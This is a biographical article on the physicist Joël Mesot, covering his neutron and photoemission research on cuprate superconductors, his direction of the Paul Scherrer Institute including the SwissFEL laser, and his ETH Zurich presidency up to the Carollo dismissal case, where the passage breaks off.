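# Joël Mesot: from neutron-scattering physicist to president of ETH Zurich

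## Training and experiments on high-temperature superconductors, 1984–2008

Joël Mesot, born in Geneva on 31 August 1964, is a Swiss experimental physicist and the president of ETH Zurich, one of Switzerland's two federal universities. He spent roughly two decades measuring superconductors, then ran a national laboratory for ten years, and has led the university since January 2019. His presidency ends on 31 December 2026. The main dates, most of them from the Swiss Federal Administration's *Curriculum Vitae Prof. Dr. Joël Mesot*, are:

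- 1984–1989: physics degree at ETH Zurich
- 1989–1992: doctorate at ETH Zurich and the Institut Laue-Langevin (ILL), a neutron research centre in Grenoble
- 1992–1997: researcher at the Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI), a federal laboratory in Villigen
- 1997–1999: researcher at Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Illinois at Chicago
- 1999–2004: researcher and group leader at PSI
- 2004–2008: head of the Laboratory for Neutron Scattering, which ETH Zurich and PSI ran jointly
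- 2008–2018: director of PSI
- since 2019: president of ETH Zurich

ETH Zurich and PSI both belong to the ETH Domain, a federal group of two universities (the other is EPFL in Lausanne) and four research institutes. The ETH Board supervises the Domain, divides its federal money and proposes presidents and directors. The Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, appoints them. It elected Mesot's successor, Günther Dissertori, a particle physicist and ETH Zurich's rector, on the Board's proposal, as Hediger reported in *Günther Dissertori neuer ETH-Zürich Präsident*. Dissertori takes over on 1 January 2027, according to Netzwoche's *Günther Dissertori wird Präsident der ETH Zürich* (2026). The Board appoints professors itself, on the president's application. Mesot was still making such applications in the first days of December 2026, when the Board appointed six professors, according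 to ETH Zurich's *Six new professors appointed* (2026).

### Education and early posts

Mesot was two years into his physics degree when Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory outside Zurich, discovered superconductivity in copper oxides. He later wrote his doctorate on these materials under Albert Furrer, a neutron physicist who collaborated with Müller for some thirty years. Mesot prepared the thesis largely in Grenoble and defended it in 1992. Its topic was the effect of the crystal field (explained below) on erbium ions in these superconductors, according to ILL's *Congratulations to Dr Joël Mesot for his appointment as President of ETH-Zurich*. The Materials Research Society in Boston gave him a graduate student award the same year.

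He then joined PSI, left for the Chicago area in 1997 to work with a second technique, and came back in 1999. He became head of the joint neutron laboratory in 2004. The federal CV lists him as a researcher and group leader until then, and the biography published by GESDA, a Geneva foundation for science and diplomacy, also dates his move from the spectroscopy group to the laboratory to 2004. The World Economic Forum's *Joël Mesot* wrongly has him heading the laboratory from his return. All three experiments described here therefore came out before he ran the laboratory.

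### Cuprates, neutrons and the crystal field

A superconductor carries current without resistance below a critical temperature, Tc. The mechanism is well understood in conventional superconductors. Vibrations of the crystal lattice bind electrons into pairs, and breaking a pair takes a minimum energy, called the gap. The copper oxides, or cuprates, superconduct at much higher temperatures, and this explanation does not obviously apply to them. In *Two Gaps Make a High-Temperature Superconductor?*, Hüfner, Hossain and colleagues (2007) point to the strong interactions between electrons in the cuprates and to the materials' layered structure, in which superconductivity arises in weakly coupled sheets of copper and oxygen.

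The pure parent compound is an insulator. It superconducts only after doping, which means changing the number of mobile charges, for example by adding oxygen. Tc rises with doping to a maximum and then falls. Physicists call crystals with less doping than this maximum requires underdoped, and those with more overdoped. Underdoped cuprates also have a pseudogap, which means that some of the electronic states near the top of the filled range disappear at a temperature T* well above Tc, while the material still has ordinary resistance. In a conventional superconductor, no such states disappear before the pairs form.

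Neutrons can penetrate deep into these crystals, which are opaque to light. In neutron scattering, physicists fire neutrons at a sample and measure how their direction and energy change. Furrer, Mesot and colleagues (1997), in *Neutron Crystal-Field Spectroscopy in Underdoped and Overdoped Copper Oxide Superconductors*, describe how to use this technique to measure charge locally. Many cuprates can hold a rare-earth ion, such as erbium or holmium, next to their copper-oxygen sheets. The charges around the ion produce an electric field at its position, called the crystal field, which splits the ion's lowest group of states into separate energy levels. For erbium, sixteen states split into eight pairs. A neutron that lifts the ion from one level to another loses the energy difference between them, usually some thousandths of an electronvolt (meV), and a peak appears in the spectrum at that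 energy.

Adding charge to the neighbouring sheet changes the field, which shifts the levels and therefore the peak. The peak's position depends on conditions close to the ion, whereas diffraction gives an average structure for the whole crystal, a difference that matters if the crystal is patchy.

### Conducting patches in ErBa2Cu3Ox

The oxygen content x of ErBa2Cu3Ox ranges from 6, where the material is a semiconductor, to 7, where it superconducts at about 90 K. As x increases, the superconducting transition temperature, Tc, rises unevenly, with plateaus near 60 K and 90 K. Mesot, Allenspach and colleagues proposed an explanation in *Neutron spectroscopic evidence for cluster formation and percolative superconductivity in ErBa2Cu3Ox* (1993).

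The lowest measured peak was a sum of three, each belonging to a stable local state, and their proportions changed as oxygen was added. If the extra oxygen had spread its charge evenly through the sheets, every erbium ion would have been in the same field and the peak would have shifted gradually as x changed. In a later retrospective, *The Barocaloric Effect*, Furrer (2017) reports that the three were strongest at oxygen contents close to 7.0, 6.5 and 6.0. He calls it "tempting" to make the natural inference that the first two correspond to metallic regions that superconduct at about 90 K and 60 K, and the last to a semiconducting region.

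Percolation theory, which deals with the point at which scattered pieces join up, explains how patches can make a superconducting crystal. If wires are laid at random along a fraction p of the links in a large square grid, they form islands while p is below one half, and no current can cross. Above one half, a single connected cluster spans the grid, and this change is abrupt even though the wires are added one at a time.

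For the crystal, the weight of each neutron peak is taken as the fraction of the material in the corresponding state, and the critical oxygen content is the value at which that fraction reaches 50%. This happens at x = 6.40 for the 60 K regions and at x = 6.84 for the 90 K regions. On this account, the patches link into a network at each of those points, and the crystal as a whole changes character. Furrer and colleagues found that these critical oxygen contents agree with the two-plateau curve of Tc.

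The agreement is fairly persuasive because the 50% threshold comes from geometry and was not adjusted to fit the fractions, which come from the neutron data. The choice of model still leaves some freedom. Randomly filling the sites of a square grid, instead of the links, gives a threshold near 59%, which would move the predicted transitions.

In another cuprate, Pr2−xCexCuO4, where cerium supplies the doping, a similar decomposition of the praseodymium peak correctly predicted that superconductivity starts at x of about 0.14. Raman spectroscopy, which measures scattered light, confirmed the neutron results. Furrer, Mesot and their co-workers later saw the same patchiness in overdoped crystals, where calcium replaced some of the erbium.

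Mesot was the first of five authors in 1993 and had studied the erbium ion for his thesis, so it is fair to say he led the work behind this result. The wider programme was Furrer's and had begun with a different question, how magnetic order among the rare-earth ions can exist alongside superconductivity. In 1995 the Swiss Physical Society gave Mesot its IBM Prize for his neutron studies of the crystal field in high-temperature superconductors.

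### The FOCUS spectrometer

Between 1992 and 1997, according to GESDA's biography, Mesot also "conceived and co-realized" the spectrometer FOCUS for SINQ, a neutron source that PSI was building. SINQ produces neutrons by driving protons into a heavy target.

FOCUS is a time-of-flight spectrometer for cold (slow) neutrons. Pulses of neutrons with a known energy hit the sample, and detectors at a known distance record when each neutron arrives. A neutron that arrives late has lost speed by giving energy to the sample. A neutron with 5 meV travels at about 978 metres a second and one with 4 meV at about 875, so over one metre they arrive roughly 0.12 milliseconds apart. Electronics can easily separate such times, and many detectors can record different directions at once.

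The word "co-realized" is accurate. According to PSI's staff page for Stefan Janssen, he was in charge of building and operating FOCUS from 1994 to 1999, while employed by the University of Saarbrücken. Mesot is first author of the 1996 design paper, with Janssen, Holitzner and Hempelmann. The team published its first results in 2000 without Mesot's name on the author list, which fits with his move to Argonne in 1997.

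### The shape of the gap in Bi2212

At Argonne he joined a group that used angle-resolved photoemission spectroscopy, or ARPES. *Photoemission in the High Tc Superconductors*, by Campuzano, Norman and Randeria, explains the method. Light of a known energy knocks electrons out of a crystal. The energy that bound an electron inside is the energy of the light minus the electron's measured kinetic energy and the fixed energy needed to leave the surface. The angle at which the electron leaves gives its momentum along the surface, which does not change on the way out. ARPES can therefore measure the gap separately for electrons moving in different directions, which is not possible with neutron linewidths.

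The electrons come only from about the top ten ångströms, a few atomic layers, so a damaged surface would spoil the measurement. The group therefore used Bi2Sr2CaCu2O8+δ (Bi2212), which splits cleanly between two bismuth-oxide layers.

The gap in cuprates is "d-wave", so its size depends on direction. Let φ be the angle around the Fermi surface, the boundary in momentum between filled and empty states. The gap has its maximum, Δmax, at φ = 0 and shrinks to zero at φ = 45°, a point called the node. In the simplest version, it follows Δmax cos 2φ.

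For *Superconducting Gap Anisotropy and Quasiparticle Interactions* (1999), Mesot, Norman and colleagues measured crystals with different oxygen contents at the Synchrotron Radiation Center in Wisconsin to see whether doping changes the shape of the superconducting gap. They used 22 eV photons with an energy resolution of 17 meV, and set the zero of energy with a piece of platinum in electrical contact with the sample. Even the raw spectra showed a change in shape. An underdoped crystal with a Tc of 75 K had a larger maximum gap than an overdoped one with a Tc of 87 K, but a smaller gap at φ = 38°, close to the node.

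To put numbers on this they fitted the gap with one more term that d-wave symmetry allows:

Δ(φ) = Δmax[B cos 2φ + (1 − B) cos 6φ]

At φ = 0 both cosines equal 1, so the maximum stays at Δmax whatever B is. The slope at the node does depend on B. Differentiating gives Δmax[−2B sin 2φ − 6(1 − B) sin 6φ], and at φ = 45° the two sines are 1 and −1, which leaves Δmax(6 − 8B). The paper defines its slope, vΔ, as half the absolute value of this derivative. For B above 0.75 that is

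vΔ = (4B − 3)Δmax

With B = 1, the slope equals Δmax, the simple d-wave result. If B were 0.9, for example, the small cos 6φ term would cut the slope by 40%, to 0.6Δmax. The overdoped crystals were consistent with B close to 1, and B fell significantly with underdoping. Mesot and his co-authors suggested that the pairing force acts over longer distances as the material approaches the insulating state, because the cos 6φ term corresponds to pairing between more distant copper sites.

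The slope also led to a test of how the electrons interact. Near the node it takes hardly any energy to break a pair, so even slight warming produces quasiparticles there (electrons together with the disturbance they drag along). These weaken the superfluid density, a measure of how much charge flows without resistance. Other laboratories measure this quantity through the penetration depth λ, the distance a magnetic field reaches into the superconductor, since the density is proportional to 1/λ². Theory gives the rate at which 1/λ² falls with temperature as proportional to

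β² vF kF / vΔ

where vF and kF are the velocity and momentum of electrons at the node. ARPES supplies everything except β, which equals 1 if the quasiparticles ignore one another.

If quasiparticles did not interact (β = 1), the flatter gap of the underdoped crystals should make the superfluid density fall faster on warming than in overdoped ones. Penetration-depth measurements showed the opposite trend. To reconcile the two, Mesot and colleagues needed a β² of 0.32 for overdoped and 0.17 for underdoped Bi2212, which means the superfluid density fell at about a third and a sixth, respectively, of the rate expected for independent quasiparticles. A model without interactions is therefore inadequate, and the discrepancy grows with underdoping.

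The direction of this result is more certain than the two numbers. Both numbers rest on one set of penetration-depth data for Bi2212, which did not extend below 17 K. Measurements on another cuprate by a group at the University of British Columbia implied a weaker dependence on doping. The paper called for better data.

A later comparison supported the nodal slope. Campuzano and colleagues compared the ratio of the two velocities at the node, about 20 according to ARPES, with a value of 19 from thermal conductivity, which β does not affect. All three reviewers had co-authored the 1999 paper, but a different group made the thermal measurement. The reviewers also noted that photoemission's resolution had since improved considerably.

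The explanation for the changing shape is more open. Hüfner and colleagues collected evidence that two gaps coexist in cuprates, a superconducting gap that dominates near the node and a pseudogap that dominates where the total gap is largest. With underdoping, the superconducting gap shrinks along with Tc while the pseudogap grows. If they are right, the measured flattening would still be valid, but the 1999 curve may have used one formula to describe two different gaps, and the longer-range pairing force would not be needed to explain the shape.

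Mesot is the first of fourteen authors on this paper. He used the same photon energy, resolution and fitting method that the group had already applied to overdoped crystals. The new part was the measurement of how the gap changes with doping.

### Heavier oxygen and the pseudogap

Back at PSI he returned to studying the crystal field, this time through the width of the peaks. An excited rare-earth ion can pass its energy to mobile charges nearby, and the faster it does so, the broader the peak. In a normal metal the width grows in proportion to temperature. Once a gap opens, an excitation with too little energy to cross it can no longer decay this way, and the peak narrows. In 1997 Furrer, Mesot and colleagues had used this effect to find a pseudogap in slightly underdoped HoBa2Cu4O8 at around 200 K, far above its Tc of about 80 K.

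The next experiment replaced ordinary oxygen-16 with oxygen-18. The two are chemically identical, but the heavier atom vibrates more slowly, so any quantity that shifts must be connected to lattice vibrations. In conventional superconductors, such a shift in Tc was an early clue to the pairing mechanism. The coefficient α measures the size of the effect and is defined so that the temperature varies as 1/M^α, where M is the atomic mass. The standard theory gives α = 0.5 for Tc.

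In HoBa2Cu4O8, Tc hardly moved: 79.0 K with oxygen-16 and 78.5 K with oxygen-18, or an α of about 0.05. The temperature at which the holmium peak changed width went from about 170 K to about 220 K. The coefficient is

α = −ln(220/170) / ln(18/16) ≈ −0.258 / 0.118 ≈ −2.2

This is more than four times the standard value for Tc and has the opposite sign. Kresin, Ovchinnikov and Wolf, in *Inhomogeneous Superconductivity and the "Pseudogap" State of Novel Superconductors*, give its uncertainty as 0.6, so the sign is clear, though the size is approximate. Replacing copper-63 with copper-65 gave an even larger coefficient, −4.9. Furrer recalls that a colleague proposed calling it the Alfa Romeo number, after the Alfa Romeo Montreal 4.9, because Müller was enthusiastic about the make.

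Rubio Temprano was first author of the oxygen paper, published in 2000, followed by Mesot, Janssen, Conder, Furrer, Mutka and Müller. Rubio Temprano also led the copper study.

One of the seven soon helped to question this interpretation. In *Unconventional isotope effects in the high-temperature cuprate superconductors*, Zhao, Keller and Conder accepted the 50 K shift but argued that the characteristic temperature might mark a fluctuating ordering of the charges, which would not require a pseudogap. They pointed to a comparable case in La1.94Sr0.06CuO4, where X-ray measurements had shown that heavier oxygen raised the charge-stripe ordering temperature from about 110 K to 180 K. In their view, the lattice was strongly involved under either interpretation.

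Magnetic resonance measurements showed a much smaller isotope effect in YBa2Cu4O8, a close relative of the holmium compound. *Comment on "Isotope Dependence of the Spin Gap in YBa2Cu4O8"* recounts an early experiment that found no isotope effect on the pseudogap, with an upper limit of 0.01 on the coefficient, and a later analysis that found a small one. *Oxygen Isotope Effect of the Plane-Copper NQR Frequency in YBa_2Cu_4O_8* quotes a positive coefficient of 0.061, almost the same as for Tc in that material. These results are hard to reconcile with −2.2 if both methods measure the same thing, but they may not. Neutron scattering can follow changes about a million times faster than magnetic resonance can, so a fluctuating pattern that looks static in neutron measurements may not appear in magnetic resonance.

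Sixteen years after the oxygen paper, Bendele, von Rohr and colleagues (2016), in *Evidence for strong lattice effects*, used X-ray absorption on La2−xSrxCuO4 and again found large negative isotope coefficients, from −4.4 in the most underdoped sample to −0.6 near the best doping, where the error bar was twice as large as the value. Over that range their temperatures agreed with earlier neutron measurements on a related compound. This second technique supports the isotope shift, although Keller and Conder were again among the authors. The shift has held up better than any particular explanation of it. Bendele and colleagues conceded that T* is ill-defined and depends on the probe, and that most researchers seem to favour a purely electronic origin for cuprate superconductivity.

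ETH Zurich gave Mesot its Latsis Prize in 2002 for his work on high-temperature superconductors using neutrons and photoemission. He then spent more of his time on management. He chaired an ILL subcommittee on structural and magnetic excitations from 2003 to 2006, took over the neutron laboratory in 2004, and became chair of PSI's research commission in 2007. On 1 August 2008 he became director of PSI.

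## Directing the Paul Scherrer Institute, 2008–2018

PSI runs research machines that are too large for a university department and lets outside scientists use them. When Mesot became director, it had three main ones: the neutron source SINQ, for which he had helped build FOCUS; a source of muons, which are short-lived, heavier relatives of the electron; and the Swiss Light Source (SLS), a ring in which fast electrons give off X-rays. About 2,000 researchers used them every year. In 2009 PSI received 1,225 applications for measuring time and could accept only about half, Mesot wrote in his foreword to the *PSI Scientific Report 2009* (2010). By May 2017 it had 2,100 employees and an annual budget of about CHF 380 million, making it Switzerland's largest research institute, according to PSI's *First experiment at SwissFEL carried out successfully*.

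His predecessor, the particle physicist Ralph Eichler, left in September 2007 to become president of ETH Zurich, as Mesot did eleven years later. Martin Jermann, PSI's long-serving chief of staff, became interim director, according to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *Neuer interimistischer Direktor am PSI* (2007).

### What the director decides

The Swiss parliament sets a four-year spending limit for the whole ETH Domain and approves the money each year. The ETH Board divides the money among the institutions, agrees targets with each one and approves their development plans. PSI's director uses the institute's share to run the existing machines and prepare new ones. Panels of scientists rank the applications for measuring time, so a director mostly influences access through the number of machines and the staff to run them.

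At the end of 2015, Mesot and his fellow directors decided on a series of reorganisations to free about 30 posts by 2020, according to the Paul Scherrer Institute's annual business report, *Geschäftsbericht 2017*. The posts were to go to a new X-ray laser called SwissFEL, cancer therapy, an upgrade of the SLS and an innovation park. The changes involved several hundred employees, although 30 posts is only about 1.5% of the 1,934 full-time equivalents PSI had in 2017.

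From July 2010 Mesot also sat on the ETH Board, where he represented all four research institutes. In November 2011 the government reappointed him as director for four years from 1 August 2012. The Federal Council's *Joël Mesot re-appointed Director of PSI* (2011) gives as reasons that his joint professorships with universities were "bearing fruit", that PSI had become a stronger link between universities and industry, and that his decision to prioritise SwissFEL had secured PSI a leading position for years to come. The Federal Council's *Reappointment of the Directors of PSI and WSL* (2016) gives similar reasons for his third term, from August 2016. The government was praising its own appointee and, with SwissFEL, its own investment, so these claims are worth checking against dates and figures.

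### SwissFEL: an inherited project

An X-ray free-electron laser produces flashes of X-rays that last tens of femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second). Atoms barely move in that time, so a series of flashes can show a chemical reaction as it happens. In *Science Opportunities at the Proposed PSI-XFEL*, Patterson, Abela and van der Veen expected the proposed laser to have a peak brightness about ten billion times that of a modern X-ray ring.

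PSI began developing an electron source for an X-ray laser in 2003, five years before Mesot took office (Bakker, Adam and colleagues, 2006, *Low emittance gun project (LEG)*). By 2007, Oppelt, Adelmann and colleagues were describing plans for a "compact and cost-effective" laser, and Eichler had made the project a personal priority. In May 2008, three months before Mesot started, PSI decided to begin with an established type of electron source, according to Stingelin's (2008) project timeline.

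In Mesot's first full year, PSI turned these plans into a design it could afford by shortening the facility from 930 to 704 metres and dropping one of its X-ray lines, Porthos. That left Aramis, for "hard" (short-wavelength) X-rays, and Athos, for "soft" (longer-wavelength) X-rays. PSI also renamed the project from PSI-XFEL to SwissFEL, partly to present it as a national facility, and showed it to the ETH Board in March 2010. SwissFEL was not Mesot's idea, but he put it ahead of PSI's other plans, and the redesign, the political approval and nearly all the construction took place while he was director.

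### How electrons produce laser-like X-rays

SwissFEL makes its X-rays in a single pass down a long tunnel:

1. A laser pulse knocks about 1.2 billion electrons out of a coated copper surface, and radio waves accelerate them as a bunch.
2. A linear accelerator raises their energy to 5.8 billion electronvolts (GeV). Along the way, magnets squeeze the bunch until it is about 30 femtoseconds long.
3. The bunch enters the undulator, a row of magnets with alternating poles, which push the electrons from side to side. Electrons that swing like this emit X-rays in the forward direction. At first each one radiates independently, and the waves are out of step.
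4. The light travels slightly faster than the electrons and gains one wavelength on them per magnet period. Its electric field therefore keeps pushing a given electron the same way, slowing some electrons and speeding up others, until they collect in thin slices one wavelength apart.
5. Electrons bunched this way radiate in step. A thousand of them give a million times the power of one electron, instead of a thousand times. The stronger light sharpens the slices further, and the power grows exponentially until the electrons can bunch no more.

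Ordinary lasers usually amplify light by sending it back and forth between mirrors, but here a long enough undulator amplifies the light without them.

The wavelength is

λ = λu(1 + K²/2) / (2γ²)

where λu is the length of one magnet period, K measures how strongly the magnets deflect the electrons, and γ is the electron's energy divided by its energy at rest, 0.511 million electronvolts (MeV). The γ² comes from two effects of relativity. For a fast electron the row of magnets is γ times shorter than it is in the tunnel, and because the electron almost keeps up with its own light, the waves shrink by a further factor of about 2γ. The K term is a correction: sideways swings slow the electron's forward progress, which lengthens the wave.

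For SwissFEL, Prat, Abela and colleagues (2020), in *A compact and cost-effective hard X-ray free-electron laser*, give a period of 15 mm and an energy of 5.8 GeV, and the nominal K is 1.2. Then γ = 5,800/0.511 ≈ 11,350 and 1 + K²/2 = 1.72, so

λ = 0.015 m × 1.72 / (2 × 11,350²) ≈ 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ m

or 0.1 nanometres (nm), about the size of an atom.

The formula also shows how PSI saved money. With the same K, magnets with a 30 mm period would need electrons of about 8.2 GeV to reach the same wavelength, and so a longer or more powerful accelerator. Japanese physicists had pioneered the combination of short magnet periods and low energy, and PSI took it further, as Prat and colleagues acknowledge. They compare the world's five hard X-ray lasers:

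| Laser | Country | Length (km) | Electron energy (GeV) | Pulses per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLS | United States | 3.0 | 14.3 | 120 |
| SACLA | Japan | 0.75 | 8.5 | 60 |
| PAL-XFEL | South Korea | 1.1 | 10 | 60 |
| European XFEL | Germany | 3.4 | 17.5 | 27,000 |
| SwissFEL | Switzerland | 0.74 | 5.8 | 100 |

The Federal Council (2018) exaggerated when it called SwissFEL the only facility of its kind in the world, since PSI's own business report had counted five comparable ones. SwissFEL had the lowest investment cost of the five, but the European XFEL delivers 270 times as many pulses. SwissFEL's low electron energy requires a very narrow, parallel beam, which means a low emittance. PSI achieved an emittance of 200 nm in the central part of the bunch, against a design value of 430 nm, and produced X-ray pulses with four times the planned energy, but the spread of energies among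 the electrons was about twice as large as planned.

### Money, construction and delays

In October 2008 PSI expected to have the money for SwissFEL by January 2012 and to begin commissioning it in January 2016. Parliament gave final approval in December 2012, nearly a year later than planned, and construction began the following spring, according to FELs of Europe's *SwissFEL*. The cost was about CHF 275 million, most of it from the federal government and CHF 30 million from the canton of Aargau's lottery funds. That estimate was the same at the opening as during construction, although PSI had not yet installed Athos. Alpiq, an energy company that fitted out the building, put the construction consortium's contract at about CHF 90 million.

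Mesot and the Swiss president, Johann Schneider-Ammann, pressed SwissFEL's red start button on 5 December 2016 in front of about 400 guests. Mesot called it the most ambitious project PSI had ever undertaken, according to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *SwissFEL inauguration* (2016). The laser was far from finished. Only three of the eventual 32 radio-frequency stations were in use to accelerate the electrons, as Schietinger explains in *Towards Full Performance Operation of SwissFEL*. They gave a beam energy of 380 MeV, about one fifteenth of the design energy. The wavelength is inversely proportional to the square of the energy, so it should have been about 23 nm. The team reported 24 nm, which is ultraviolet light and more than 200 times the target wavelength.

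PSI opened SwissFEL to experiments in stages, without waiting for full power. The first experiment ran from 27 November to 4 December 2017 with a group from the University of Rennes, according to CERN Courier's *SwissFEL carries out first experiment* (2018). The researchers hit tiny crystals of a titanium oxide, Ti3O5, with an infrared laser and used X-rays to follow their change from semiconductor to metal, an effect that might be useful for data storage. The accelerator was running at 2.45 GeV, well below its design energy. To get shorter wavelengths, the team used the third harmonic, a component of the X-rays at a third of the main wavelength.

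The Paul Scherrer Institute's *First serial femtosecond crystallography (SFX) pilot user experiment* describes the first protein experiment, which PSI scientists ran in August 2018 with two drug companies, leadXpro and Heptares. The method uses a stream of very small crystals and X-ray flashes short enough to record each crystal's structure before the radiation destroys it. The experiment was mainly meant to prepare the station for later work, so it was more a test of the equipment than a contribution to drug development.

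SwissFEL reached its design values and began regular operation for outside users in early 2019, just after Mesot had left. In its report for 2009, PSI had promised access from 2016, about three years earlier. PSI had meant to complete Athos by 2018 but later scheduled its first regular users for autumn 2020. Late approval accounts for some of the delay. In its 2017 list of risks, PSI also named technical complexity and quality problems in the manufacture of components. It rated further delay and a cost overrun each at 3 on a six-point scale of likelihood, and federal budget cuts at 4. In the same report, PSI complained that growing federal influence on the ETH Domain made financial planning uncertain, which could affect research.

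### Joint professorships and the innovation park

PSI staff had long taught at universities. From autumn 2008 Mesot pushed for joint professorships, in which a university and PSI choose a candidate together and the new professor works at both. PSI gets better access to students, and the university gets teaching on methods it could not offer alone. In 2009 PSI filled seven such posts jointly with ETH Zurich, EPFL and the University of Bern, in fields from particle physics to radiochemistry. PSI advertised three more in 2017, each of which included leading a PSI laboratory.

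Mesot expanded an existing policy of creating these posts, and the government wrote in 2016 that he had "multiplied" them. PSI's academic ties overall appear to have grown more modestly. In 2009, 44 of its scientists were professors or lecturers at universities, and in 2017 more than 60 were professors or *Privatdozenten* (qualified university lecturers). The categories do not match exactly, and the totals include people who held no joint chair, so the joint posts alone may have grown faster.

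The innovation park was more clearly new. PSI and the canton of Aargau created PARK INNOVAARE next to the institute, and Mesot sat on the board of the park company. The first firms arrived in 2015, and by the end of 2017 there were nine. One was GratXray, a spin-off of PSI and ETH Zurich that was developing a breast scanner from an imaging method first used at the SLS. leadXpro, the company involved in the 2018 protein experiment, also settled there. The park was still short of money for its buildings. In 2017 PSI rated the likelihood that the park company would find no investor at 4 out of 6, higher than that of a further delay to SwissFEL.

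### Proton therapy and energy research

PSI has treated cancer patients with protons since 1984. Protons release most of their energy just before they stop, so doctors can choose a beam energy that puts most of the dose in the tumour and spares the tissue behind it. In 1996 PSI introduced a technique that scans a narrow beam through the tumour spot by spot. Jermann had led the expansion of the programme before Mesot became director. Under Mesot, PSI opened two more treatment units, Gantry 2 in 2013 and, in cooperation with the University Hospital Zurich, Gantry 3 in 2018. A gantry is a rotating structure that can aim the beam from different angles. Both units were still available for patients in 2025, according to PSI's *Facts and figures*. The government later listed the proton centre among the milestones of Mesot's directorship, although he had expanded its capacity rather than founded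 it.

Energy research changed more, largely because of federal policy. PSI had been formed from two institutes, one of which was the federal reactor institute. In 2011, the year of the Fukushima accident, Switzerland decided to phase out nuclear power. PSI kept its nuclear division, which concentrated on reactor safety and waste storage. The phase-out also removed any remaining use for 20 kilograms of plutonium from an old research reactor, which left PSI for the United States in January 2016.

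PSI led two national competence centres, on biomass and energy storage, and built a test platform for turning surplus renewable electricity into gas. Its engineers used hydrogen to convert the carbon dioxide in raw biogas into more methane. In a 1,000-hour test at Zurich's Werdhölzli sewage and fermentation plant, this raised the biogas yield by about 60%. The test showed that the process works at the scale of a commercial plant, but in 2017 PSI and its partner, the utility Energie 360°, were still looking for a manufacturer. PSI's income from energy companies was falling because the industry was in difficulty.

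Mesot's last large project at PSI was SLS 2.0, an upgrade of the SLS that entered its design phase in 2017. He left it to his successors when he moved to ETH Zurich with nineteen months remaining in his third term.

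## Appointment and two terms as ETH Zurich president, 2019–2026

Mesot left PSI early because the presidency of ETH Zurich became vacant. Lino Guzzella, who had held it since 2015, announced in May 2018 that he would not stand for a second term. The ETH Board advertised the post and took nominations, and had forty candidates, eighteen of them women. A committee under the Board's president, Fritz Schiesser, ran the selection in several stages, including an external assessment. The Board backed Mesot unanimously. The government appointed him to a four-year term on 24 October 2018, and he took over from Guzzella on 1 January 2019.

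The Federal Council said it chose Mesot mainly for his standing as a scientist and his skill in managing research institutions, and pointed to his record at PSI. It also expected the federal universities to play a crucial part as digital technology spread through society. Mesot knew the Board well, having sat on it since 2010. Running ETH Zurich, with more than 20,000 students and over 500 professors, was a much larger job than running PSI.

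### What the president can decide

The basic rules are in the Bundesversammlung's *Bundesgesetz über die Eidgenössischen Technischen Hochschulen* (1991), parliament's law on the ETH Domain, usually called the ETH Act. It gives the president overall responsibility for running the university, and every matter that no other body has the power to decide. An ordinance of the ETH-Rat (2003), the ETH Board under its German name, sets out what the president must share with the Executive Board, the university's management team. The main decisions fall out like this:

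| Decision | Who takes it |
|---|---|
| Choice of president | Federal Council, on the ETH Board's proposal |
| Other members of the Executive Board | ETH Board, on the president's proposal |
| Appointment of professors | ETH Board, on ETH Zurich's application |
| Opening, closing and organising departments; study regulations; quality control | Executive Board, by simple majority |
| Four-year spending limit for the ETH Domain | Parliament |
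| Division of the federal money | ETH Board |
| Tuition fees | ETH Board, within limits set by parliament |
| Use of donations and other outside money | ETH Zurich, under the ETH Board's rules |
| Everything else at ETH Zurich | President |

The president has the casting vote if the Executive Board is tied. As president, he also sits on the ETH Board, but since November 2021 the ETH Act has barred him from voting there on how to divide federal funding or whom to propose as a president. The same rule applies to the representative of the research institutes, a position Mesot held when the Board proposed him as president of ETH Zurich in 2018.

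Mesot's strongest tool is probably planning professorships. Twice a year he presents the plan to the ETH Board, which only takes note of it, so he has a large say in which fields get a chair. He cannot tell professors what to work on, because they teach and research independently. He must also consult the teaching staff, junior academics, students, and administrative and technical staff before any decision of general interest.

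### The dismissal of Marcella Carollo

On 12 March 2019, ten weeks after Mesot took office, ETH Zurich asked the ETH Board to dismiss Marcella Carollo, a professor of astronomy. No ETH Zurich professor had ever lost a post this way, according to Swissinfo, which cited the news agency Keystone-SDA.

The case was more than two years old by then. The fullest account is the Federal Administrative Court's judgment on the dismissal, *Urteil vom 6. April 2022* (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, 2022). In January 2017 one of Carollo's doctoral students complained to the university's ombuds office, which then received nine written statements from current and former staff of the Institute for Astronomy, who accused Carollo of weak leadership and disrespectful behaviour. In March, Guzzella's administration agreed with Carollo on personal coaching for her and a second supervisor for her new doctoral students,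 but did not investigate. The ombuds office thought the measures inadequate and wrote to the ETH Board in July, and in October the Board told ETH Zurich to hold an inquiry.

An outside lawyer questioned Carollo and 35 other people and reported on 3 October 2018. The lawyer found that she had put staff under heavy pressure, expected them to be available at all times and checked their work too closely. She had been condescending to people whose work displeased her, and had criticised some so harshly that they burst into tears. She had put further pressure on already insecure staff by delaying contract renewals. The lawyer concluded that she had repeatedly violated her employees' personal rights and recommended dismissing her without prior warning. A separate inquiry cleared her of research misconduct.

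Five days after the government chose Mesot, Guzzella appointed a committee of three professors from ETH Zurich and three from elsewhere to consider whether dismissing Carollo was appropriate. In February 2019 they advised against it on legal grounds. ETH Zurich had done nothing for years and had never given her a warning with time to improve, so a court would probably find a dismissal unjustified. They thought the lawyer's report gave too much weight to negative statements, but they found the accusations largely true at their core and her behaviour unacceptable. They recommended taking her off doctoral supervision, permanently or for at least two years, and after that letting her supervise only as part of a team. They also recommended coaching, two years' probation and an assessment every six months.

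ETH Zurich went ahead anyway. It argued that a professor who may not train young researchers cannot do the job, that Carollo showed no insight into her conduct, and that trust had broken down beyond repair. In April it published both documents in anonymised form because newspapers were already quoting from them. In the accompanying statement, it said it had based its request on the inquiry report "as well as the recommendation of a committee". This was misleading because the committee had recommended the opposite.

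The ETH Board ended Carollo's contract on 11 July 2019, effective 31 January 2020. Mesot recused himself from the decision because he was president of the university that had requested it.

Carollo appealed. She denied the accusations and said that she was the victim of bullying herself, according to Swissinfo's *Professor takes ETH Zurich to court over bullying case*. She told the court that she was the victim of a plot, that the inquiry was deliberately one-sided, and that ETH Zurich had treated male professors more leniently. She wanted her job back or, failing that, two payments of a year's salary each.

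Federal employment law normally requires a warning before an employer dismisses someone for misconduct. The employer can skip it only if it would clearly be useless, and the threshold for that is high. The ETH Board had offered three ways round the requirement, and the court rejected them all:

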